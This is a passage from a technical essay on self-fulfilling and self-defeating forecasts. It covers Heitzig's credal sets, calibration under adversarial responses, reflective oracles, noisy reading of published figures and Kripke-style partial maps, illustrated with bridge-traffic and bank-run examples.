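Since accuracy doesn't determine the map, something else must select it. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design gives this task to the Scaffold and keeps it away from the Predictor, the trained system that estimates probabilities. The Predictor's training data and starting assumptions determine the ideal answer to each question about a released figure, so the Predictor has no fixed point to choose. Its training must never reward it for the consequences of its answers. Consequences that people later observe can enter the data for a future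 training run, but only as ordinary observations.

The Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it, for example, to choose the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm. If the harm is a bank failure, it would release 0.1. Before releasing any forecast, it compares the predicted probability of harm with and without the release, and withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise that probability too much.

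The same division would work for maps. The Predictor would estimate S(M, p) for candidate maps, and the Scaffold would publish the one that lists 0.1 throughout. If each entry affects only the response to its own forecast, the Scaffold can choose the eleven entries separately. If entries affect one another, it may have to compare whole maps.

A simpler rule, always using the smallest correct entry, would pick the same map, but only because the entries are probabilities of failure. If they were probabilities of survival, using the smallest entries would cause the bank to fail. The harm criterion picks the same map under either wording, but somebody has to specify the harm. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a very difficult normative question and don't resolve it.

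### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes avoiding the choice by reporting a *credal set*, meaning a set of probabilities, instead of a single figure. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. An announcement of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would prove correct, although 0.8 is unstable, because corrections that start slightly above or below it lead to 0.9 or 0.1. Whichever figure the oracle picks, it makes a decision about the company that the question gave it no grounds to make.

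Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle reports the set C. For a set with one member, this is the ordinary response, so f({p}) = R(p). The empty set counts as a refusal to answer, so f(∅) is the probability of success after a refusal.

Requiring only that f(C) belong to C still leaves the oracle with a choice. Both {0.1} and {0.9} meet this requirement, and they have no member in common, so there is no smallest acceptable answer. The range from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information. The requirement also doesn't account for readers who narrow the answer down. An investor who hears "0.1 or 0.9" might act as if the oracle had said 0.9.

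Heitzig therefore requires that

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The right-hand side collects the outcomes that follow when readers act as if any part C′ of the report were the whole report. C must contain exactly these outcomes. The oracle reports the smallest C that meets this condition.

### Why a smallest set exists

Define an operator F by

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The sets that meet Heitzig's condition are the fixed points of F. If D contains C, it also contains every part of C, so F(D) contains F(C). This property makes F *isotone*. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, every isotone operator on a complete lattice has a smallest fixed point. The sets of numbers between 0 and 1 form a complete lattice because any collection of them has an intersection and a union.

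The proof uses sets that are *closed under reactions*, meaning sets C with F(C) ⊆ C. The whole interval from 0 to 1 is one such set. Let K be the intersection of all of them. Since K is contained in each such set C, F(K) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. This holds for every such C, so F(K) ⊆ K. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(K)) ⊆ F(K), so F(K) is also closed under reactions and therefore contains K. Hence F(K) = K. Every fixed point is closed under reactions and so contains K, which makes K the smallest fixed point.

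The argument doesn't require readers to respond continuously, or even sensibly. Results that apply a rule directly to sets usually need stronger assumptions. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies rules that repeatedly update closed, convex sets of probabilities. It proves that, under certain conditions, a continuous rule leaves at least one set unchanged, and it shows how a discontinuous rule can fail to do so. In one version of the counterexample, the rule moves an interval down by 0.1 if its upper end is at least 0.9, and up by 0.1 otherwise, so no interval stays where it is. Heitzig's F avoids this failure even when f is discontinuous, because it collects the reactions to every part of a set.

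The smallest set is never empty, because the empty set is a subset of every report and f(∅) is therefore in every fixed point. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary forecast. The oracle can calculate the set by starting from ∅ and applying F repeatedly. The numbers this produces sometimes approach a limit that no stage contains, so Heitzig restricts reports to closed sets, which contain such limits. If f is continuous, adding the limits to the numbers from all the stages gives the smallest closed answer.

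### The start-up's answer

In the start-up example, Heitzig supposes success has a probability of 0.4 if the oracle declines to answer. The founder reacts to the midpoint of the reported range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls the probability of success back towards 0.4. Applying F repeatedly gives every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered points up to 0.40. The answer includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9, because corrections that start at 0.4 fall towards 0.1.

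Heitzig offers an *even-handed* variant for anyone who objects to this omission: the smallest self-consistent set that contains 0.4 and all three self-consistent forecasts. It runs from 0.10 to 0.90. A rule fixed in advance determines both answers, so the oracle has no discretion, but its designers must still decide which answer to use. Heitzig leaves open which is better.

The oracle could instead report every probability that any answer could produce. This also involves no choice, but it gives too little information. For the start-up, the reactions to single figures alone cover everything from 0.05 to 0.95. Such a list can also include probabilities that it cannot produce. A probability of 0.05 results only if the oracle announces zero, which isn't on the list. A reader who adopts any part of the list brings about a probability of at least 0.07.

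Limiting reports to intervals gives simpler answers. Heitzig proves that the answer runs from f(∅) to the self-consistent forecast that repeated corrections would reach from there, provided that the response to single forecasts is continuous, a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to its members. If the founder didn't mind wide ranges, her answer would run from 0.1 to 0.4.

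The answer depends heavily on what happens when the oracle gives no forecast. Suppose the bank in the table above has a 0.7 chance of a run when depositors hear no forecast, and they react to the midpoint of any range they hear. Heitzig's interval is then 0.7 to 0.9, and reporting it leads to a run with probability 0.82. A Scaffold that chose the less harmful forecast would announce 0.1, and the chance of a run would then be 0.1. Heitzig suggests the smallest set as a criterion for the Scaffold because it involves no human judgement, but for the same reason it ignores harm.

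A set can also be less informative than a correct single forecast. The smooth bridge jams with probability 0.9 when drivers hear nothing, so every set the oracle can report must include 0.9, even though this is the kind of private forecast Heitzig rejected. If drivers adopt 0.9, the risk is 0.18, so the set must include that too. If drivers react to the midpoint of a range, the smallest interval runs from 0.18 to 0.9, although an announcement of 0.5 would have been exactly right.

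### The step-shaped bridge

Heitzig's method is more useful where no single forecast is correct. Suppose the bridge with the step-shaped response jams with probability 0.5 if the service reports nothing. If the service reports a set, the navigation app uses the midpoint between the set's lowest and highest members. The bridge then jams with probability 0.2 if the midpoint is at least 0.5, and 0.8 otherwise.

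Applying F to the empty set gives the first stage, {0.5}. If the app adopts 0.5, the risk is 0.2, so the second stage is {0.2, 0.5}. If it adopts 0.2, the risk is 0.8, so the third stage is {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}. This set has eight subsets.

| Part that the app adopts | Midpoint | Probability of a jam |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 0.5 |
| {0.2} | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| {0.5} | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| {0.8} | 0.8 | 0.2 |
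| {0.2, 0.5} | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| {0.2, 0.8} | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| {0.5, 0.8} | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The right-hand column contains only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the service can report these three figures and be correct. The even-handed variant gives the same set, because there are no self-consistent forecasts to add. But these are also the only three outcomes any report could produce, so on this bridge the smallest self-consistent set is no more informative than a list of every possible reaction.

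The guarantee also assumes that everyone adopts the same part of the report. Suppose 30% of drivers use apps that adopt 0.2, the rest use apps that adopt 0.8, and each group affects the risk in proportion to its size. The risk is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, which is not in the set. An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 would contain the risk for any such split of drivers.

### Reporting a set of maps

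Heitzig doesn't consider sets of response maps, but the argument extends to them because it needs only sets ordered by inclusion. Let a report be a set of maps, and let f give the map of what would actually follow each announcement once readers had that report. The service looks for the smallest set whose members are exactly the maps that f gives for its subsets. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, this smallest set always exists. Every set that meets the condition contains the map of R, because the empty set is one of its subsets and the outcomes are those of R when the service publishes no maps.

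For the bank, this can remove the choice among 2,048 maps. Suppose that without a map, depositors respond to the announcement as they would to an entry, so that R(p) is 0.9 for forecasts of at least 0.5 and 0.1 for the others. Publishing the map of R then changes nothing, because each entry prompts the same behaviour as its forecast, so the smallest set contains only that map. An even-handed set must include all 2,048, and depositors would learn from it only that each entry is either 0.1 or 0.9.

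A set of maps can be correct even when no single map is. One example is the assistant described earlier, which reversed every entry of maps A to D. In map C, the map of R, every announcement proves false. In map B, every announcement comes true. Publishing C leads to the outcomes in B, and publishing B leads to the outcomes in C. If the assistant responds only to the announcement when it finds both maps, the outcomes are those in C, so the smallest correct set is {B, C}.

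This report is correct, but a driver who hears "jam" learns only that the bridge will either jam or stay clear. The only information in the set is that the two announcements would have opposite results. Even that is lost if the service lists the possible outcomes for each announcement separately to simplify the report, because both lines then read "jam or clear", which allows all four maps.

The service would also need to know far more about its readers. Checking the set of 2,048 maps directly means working out how readers would react to each of its subsets, and the number of subsets has 617 digits. A rule such as "depositors use the midpoint of the listed entries" makes the calculation easy, but the result then depends on how accurately the rule describes depositors.

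## Randomised, approximate and incomplete maps

The threshold assistant sends everyone over the bridge when the entry is below 0.5 and diverts everyone otherwise, so every entry is wrong by at least 0.5. The service may do better if the entries only have to be right on average over many evenings, if drivers read them imprecisely, or if it leaves some of them blank.

### Entries that are right on average

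A forecaster is *calibrated* if, over many days, it rains on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Suppose the bridge service publishes a new map each evening, and drivers react to the entry m that they look up. Out of T evenings, let n(m) be the number with the entry m, and a(m) the share of those evenings on which the bridge jammed. The calibration error is

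K = the sum, over all entries m, of (n(m)/T) × |a(m) − m|.

K treats each entry separately, which matters because a forecaster can match the overall average while getting every entry wrong. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) describe a forecaster who only has to match that average, and who publishes 1 if the number of jams so far exceeds the sum of the past entries and 0 if it falls short. With the threshold assistant, the bridge stays clear after every 1 and jams after every 0, so each entry is as wrong as it could be and K equals 1. The averages still agree, because the service publishes each figure on half the evenings and the bridge jams on half of them.

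### Hiding the draw

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat calibration as a game against an opponent who controls the events. A forecaster that randomises can bring its calibration error as close to zero as it likes, but for any forecaster that doesn't, some sequence of events will leave it miscalibrated. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and past record, but has to act without seeing the forecaster's latest random draw.

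*A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a simple method. The service divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and uses their midpoints as entries. If the bridge has jammed after some entry at a rate within that entry's interval, the service publishes that entry. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring entries, such as 0.45 and 0.55, where the bridge has jammed too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. The service then publishes one of the two at random.

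If the two errors are equally large, the service tosses a coin to choose between 0.45 and 0.55. If the bridge then jams, an entry of 0.45 adds to the excess of jams after 0.45, while an entry of 0.55 reduces the shortage after 0.55 by the same amount. Both entries are equally likely, so the expected effects cancel, as they do if the bridge stays clear. The assistant cannot make the record worse on average because it has no information about which entry it must falsify. Over many evenings, the calibration error falls to about 0.05, half the width of an interval, and narrower intervals reduce it further.

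The method fails if the assistant sees the entry before it acts. The assistant can then send everyone over the bridge after 0.45 and divert everyone after 0.55, and both errors grow every evening. A hidden draw therefore protects the service's record only if drivers choose a road before they see the entry, so the entry can't help them choose. The service can safely publish the odds of each entry, but those odds don't give tonight's risk, because calibration restricts only long-run averages.

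Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that even with a hidden draw, the error can in general shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of evenings. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many evenings. They also study narrow intervals as an alternative to random forecasts.

### When readers see the entry first

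In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) call forecasts *leaky* if the opponent learns them before acting. Forecasts from any method without randomness are leaky, because an opponent who knows the method can calculate the next one. The threshold assistant then keeps the calibration error at 0.5 or more.

Foster and Hart respond by changing the test. Ordinary calibration treats 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated forecasts. Suppose it rains on 80 of the 100 days with the first forecast and on 10 of the 200 days with the second. Each forecast is badly wrong, but overall it rained on 90 of 300 days, or 30%. *Smooth calibration* pools such nearby forecasts, giving more weight to those that are closer together.

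A service can pass this test against the threshold assistant by alternating between entries of 0.5001 and 0.4999. The bridge stays clear after the first and jams after the second, so the ordinary calibration error is about 0.5. If the weight falls steadily to zero at a distance of 0.01, the smoothed error is only about 0.005. Foster and Hart prove that, for any chosen tolerance, some method without randomness can bring the smoothed error within it against every opponent while looking back only a fixed number of evenings.

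The method is also useful when readers are not hostile. If the outcome is a fixed continuous function of the forecast, most of the forecasts the method produces are close to self-consistent forecasts. A forecaster can therefore find self-consistent forecasts this way without knowing the response function in advance.

Vovk and colleagues reach a similar result through betting. Before the forecaster chooses an entry, an imaginary sceptic announces a stake b(m) for every possible entry m. If y is 1 for a jam and 0 otherwise, the sceptic gains b(m)(y − m). If b is continuous, the forecaster can always prevent a gain. It chooses an entry where b is zero if there is one. If b is positive everywhere, it publishes 1, because y − 1 is never positive. If b is negative everywhere, it publishes 0.

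This becomes a forecasting method if the sceptic's stake at m is the sum of past errors y − m on evenings with similar entries. The forecaster then corrects its own past mistakes by denying this sceptic a profit, which is how *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the approach. With the threshold assistant, jams after entries below 0.5 push the next entry up, and clear evenings after higher entries push it down, so the entries approach 0.5.

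The sceptic's bets must vary continuously with the entry. Otherwise, the sceptic could win every evening by betting on a jam when the entry was below 0.5 and against one when it wasn't. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) shows that smoothing such discontinuous bets gives a corresponding result for random forecasts.

Vovk and colleagues observe that nobody who reads the entries with limited precision can detect the failure at 0.5. That is reassuring for human readers, but an app can read every digit. When the service alternates between 0.5001 and 0.4999, a driver who checks the fourth decimal place knows for certain whether the bridge will jam, even though the published risk is about one half.

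### Perdomo's result

A calibrated forecaster can also ignore useful information. If the bridge jams on match days and at no other time, and half of all days are match days, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, uses a stricter standard called *multicalibration*, which takes known circumstances x into account. Each test c gives an evening a weight c(x, m) between −1 and 1, and the predictor passes if

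|the average of c(x, m)(y − m)| ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted error. A test that gives every evening a weight of 1 compares only the overall averages. Other tests can single out match days or entries near 0.5.

Perdomo proves that a predictor can learn to pass any finite set of tests that vary continuously with the prediction, even if the outcome depends on the prediction people see and a small change in that prediction can abruptly change the response. The predictor first makes a series of predictions, adjusting each for earlier errors, and saves the rule it used each time. It then picks one of those rules at random for each new case.

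The result applies to response maps if x is the announced forecast and m is its entry. Each rule is then a map, and each evening the service publishes one of its old maps, drawn at random. The result requires drivers to react only to the announcement and its entry, so it excludes drivers who judge the map as a whole. It also doesn't cover entries for forecasts that the service never announces.

With eleven tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound guarantees an error below 0.05 only after about 64,000 evenings, or 174 years. The bound allows for the worst case. A bank that assesses thousands of applicants a month would collect that much data much sooner.

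A predictor can pass the tests and still be inaccurate in the ordinary sense. In Perdomo's example, the response is R(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 0.5 and R(p) = p − 0.01 for higher ones. No single forecast is self-consistent, but a predictor that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it can pass every continuous test to any desired precision. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here, because the event is nearly a coin toss. A forecast of 0 or 1 would make the predicted outcome almost certain and reduce the average squared error to 0.01.

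Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must also influence events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. But whether steering is an improvement depends on what it brings about, and in the bank run the most predictable outcome was the run itself.

### Reflective oracles

SamEisenstat's reflective oracle could answer at random only when a program's probability of outputting 1 was exactly one half. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines such an oracle for any threshold t. If the probability equals t, the oracle may give either answer, because "at least t" and "at most t" are then both true.

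Suppose the assistant asks the oracle whether a jam is more likely than 0.7, diverts everyone if the answer is yes, and sends everyone over the bridge if it is no. The oracle randomises only because a definite yes or no would make itself false. As with SamEisenstat's program that did the opposite of the oracle's answer, the probability of a jam must equal the threshold, so the bridge jams with probability 0.7 and the oracle returns yes on 30% of evenings.

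A map that lists 0.7 is then correct. The assistant has to use the oracle's answers instead of the printed number, because the entry would be false if the assistant read it and always diverted drivers at 0.7 or more. A driver who only wants to save time has no reason to object, since both roads are equally good at the threshold. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that programs using this method always choose a best action, and that several such programs together play a Nash equilibrium.

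The oracle must also give each reader a fresh answer. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls are independent, even when the question is the same. If the service published one answer for everybody and it was yes, the assistant would divert all the drivers. The risk would then be zero for anyone who had read the answer, so publishing the draw brings back the original problem.

Reflective oracles do not settle which prediction to make when several are possible. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium, some oracle leads to it. If depositors withdraw their money when their bank is more likely than not to fail, one oracle leads to a run and another prevents it.

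*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach their answers through successive guesses. According to the paper, real-world versions are at least distantly plausible, but it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. In the bridge example, that would require competing navigation companies to rely on one source.

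### Noisy and rounded entries

A published entry can be correct if drivers misread it slightly. Suppose each driver perceives the entry m with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, then crosses if the perceived figure is below 0.5. If the probability of a jam equals the share of drivers who cross, it is

Φ((0.5 − m)/0.05),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This falls continuously as m rises, so it equals m at exactly one point, which is 0.5. The next table compares this with exact reading and with rounding to the nearest tenth.

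| Entry published | Risk if drivers read it exactly | Risk with random misreading | Risk if drivers round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 1 | 0.885 | 1 |
| 0.46 | 1 | 0.788 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.579 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.421 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 0 | 0.115 | 0 |

Rounding doesn't help, because it only moves the jump from 0.5 to 0.45. Drivers read 0.45 as 0.5 and stay away, but they read anything just below 0.45 as 0.4 and cross. No entry is correct, and the closest one, 0.45, is wrong by 0.45.

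Random rounding helps. Suppose drivers round 0.46 up to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and down to 0.4 with probability 0.4, and round other entries in the same proportional way. For an entry m between 0.4 and 0.5, the risk is then (0.5 − m)/0.1. This equals m when m is 5/11, or about 0.455, so that entry is correct.

With either kind of noise, the correct entry depends on how people misread, just as it depended on the exact thresholds when drivers used several assistants. If drivers in the bell-curve example perceive entries as 0.02 too high on average, the correct entry drops to about 0.482. Without this bias, republishing the observed risk also fails, because near 0.5 the risk changes about eight times as fast as the entry. But moving the entry only a tenth of the way towards the observed risk each time takes it from 0.49 to 0.499 in one step.

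The service can't get the same benefit by adding the noise itself before publication. If it keeps 0.5 on file and prints 0.47, the assistant reads 0.47 and the bridge jams. The figure on file is correct as the average risk over many evenings, but the printed map is wrong by 0.53. The noise has to arise after publication, when the figure is read, which is plausible for people who glance at a newspaper but much less so for software.

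Reading the map less precisely can also make a correct map possible when drivers judge the map as a whole. No map was correct when drivers trusted the service only if its map contained a self-consistent forecast. Suppose instead that all drivers trust the map if some entry equals its forecast, none do if the closest entry misses by 0.1 or more, and the share falls steadily in between. A map that lists 0.68 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0.44 for the rest is then correct. Its closest entry, at a forecast of 0.5, misses by 0.06, so 40% of drivers trust the map. The risk is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 after a low forecast and 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44 after a high one.

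### Filling in only what is settled

The service could also fill in the entries it can get right and leave the others blank. Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) used a similar method for sentences about truth, some of which are paradoxical. For example, "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false.

Kripke allows sentences to lack a truth value and assigns values in stages. "Snow is white" gets its value from the colour of snow, so "'Snow is white' is true" can get one at the next stage. Later stages add values but never change earlier ones, and eventually no new sentence gets a value. Sentences that have one by then are *grounded*. The paradoxical sentence never gets one. Neither does "This sentence is true", although we could consistently call it either true or false.

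To adapt this to a map, the service starts with every entry blank. It fills in an entry only if the outcome after that forecast would be the same no matter which of the remaining blanks it filled in, or how. It then repeats the check with the new entries in place. This resembles the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *supervaluations*, one of several schemes that Kripke says would work.

Suppose the service uses five forecasts, the bridge either jams or stays clear, and drivers cross if they look up a blank entry.

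| Forecast announced | What decides the outcome | Final entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone crosses, whatever the map lists | jam (stage 1) |
| 0.25 | drivers bring about the opposite of the entry for 0 | clear (stage 2) |
| 0.5 | drivers bring about the opposite of the entry for 0.5 | blank |
| 0.75 | drivers bring about whatever the entry for 0.75 lists | blank |
| 1 | everyone stays away, whatever the map lists | clear (stage 1) |

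Every filled entry stays correct after publication because the service has checked it against every way of completing the map, including the one it publishes. The argument does not require continuity. It also holds however readers react, whereas Scott's construction excluded the assistant.

The entry for 0.5 is blank because no answer there could be correct, as with the paradoxical sentence. The entry for 0.75 is blank because either answer would be correct, as with "This sentence is true", and the service avoids choosing what will happen by leaving it blank. The wording of an entry doesn't show which kind it is. Kripke makes the same point with the statement that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. The statement is normally harmless, but it becomes paradoxical if Nixon has said that everything the speaker says about Watergate is true and Nixon's other assertions about it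 are evenly split between true and false.

When entries are probabilities, this rule can leave too much blank. On the smooth bridge with 30% of drivers looking up the entry, each possible entry for a forecast of 0.2 leads to a different risk, so the rule leaves the entry blank, although 0.635 would be correct. The service can do better by treating a blank as the range from 0 to 1. If drivers act on some figure in that range, the risk must lie between 0.548 and 0.788. If they act on a figure in this narrower range, the risk must lie between 0.599 and 0.657, and further rounds converge on 0.635. With the threshold assistant, the range never narrows.

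### How readers can exploit a blank

A blank entry cannot be false, but readers may be able to work out what will happen when an entry is left blank. In the example, drivers who find a blank beside 0.5 cross the bridge, and it jams. A driver who knows this can save time by taking the other road. The service can predict the jam too, but if it filled in "jam", the bridge would stay clear and the entry would be false.

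Philosophers call the corresponding problem the *strengthened liar*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives the example "This sentence is not true." If we reply that the sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it says. According to Gaifman's *Pointer to Truth* (1992), the difficulty is that we seem unable to state the true conclusion without repeating the sentence whose truth we deny. Kripke accepts that his method does not remove this limit, and that we need a second, richer language to say that the paradoxical sentence is not true. The service's equivalent of that language is a private record of what follows each blank.

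Drivers may also learn from experience that the bridge jams after a blank, and start to read a blank as a prediction of a jam. If they all do this, the bridge will stay clear on those evenings until they learn that it now stays clear after a blank.

None of this can make the filled entries wrong, because the service allowed for every reaction to blanks before filling them in. But if readers dislike blanks, the service may be able to fill in very few entries. Suppose everyone avoids the bridge whenever the map contains a blank, and follows the rules in the table only when the map is complete. The service can then fill in only the entry for 1. Because the other four entries are blank, the bridge will stay clear after every announcement. The service knows this but cannot fill in the blanks, because if the map were complete, everyone would cross the bridge after a forecast of 0.

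### What each method gives up

The methods place different demands on readers, and each has its own cost.

| Method | What readers must do | What the service gives up |
|---|---|---|
| hidden draw | act before they see the entry | any use of the entry in tonight's decisions |
| smooth calibration | nothing in particular | accuracy on each evening |
| reflective oracle | accept a random answer when the risk equals their threshold, from an oracle they all share | a single answer that everyone can read |
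| noisy reading | misread entries in a way the service can predict | control over the correct entry, which depends on their errors |
| blanks | nothing in particular | every entry that is not settled in advance |

Only a reflective oracle or noisy reading gives the threshold assistant's users a definite figure that is correct tonight. That figure is 0.5, the point at which the assistant switches roads, so it gives a driver almost no reason to prefer either road. Leaving entries blank is more useful when most of the map does not depend on its readers. In the example with five forecasts, the service could publish three reliable entries without knowing how drivers would react to the other two.
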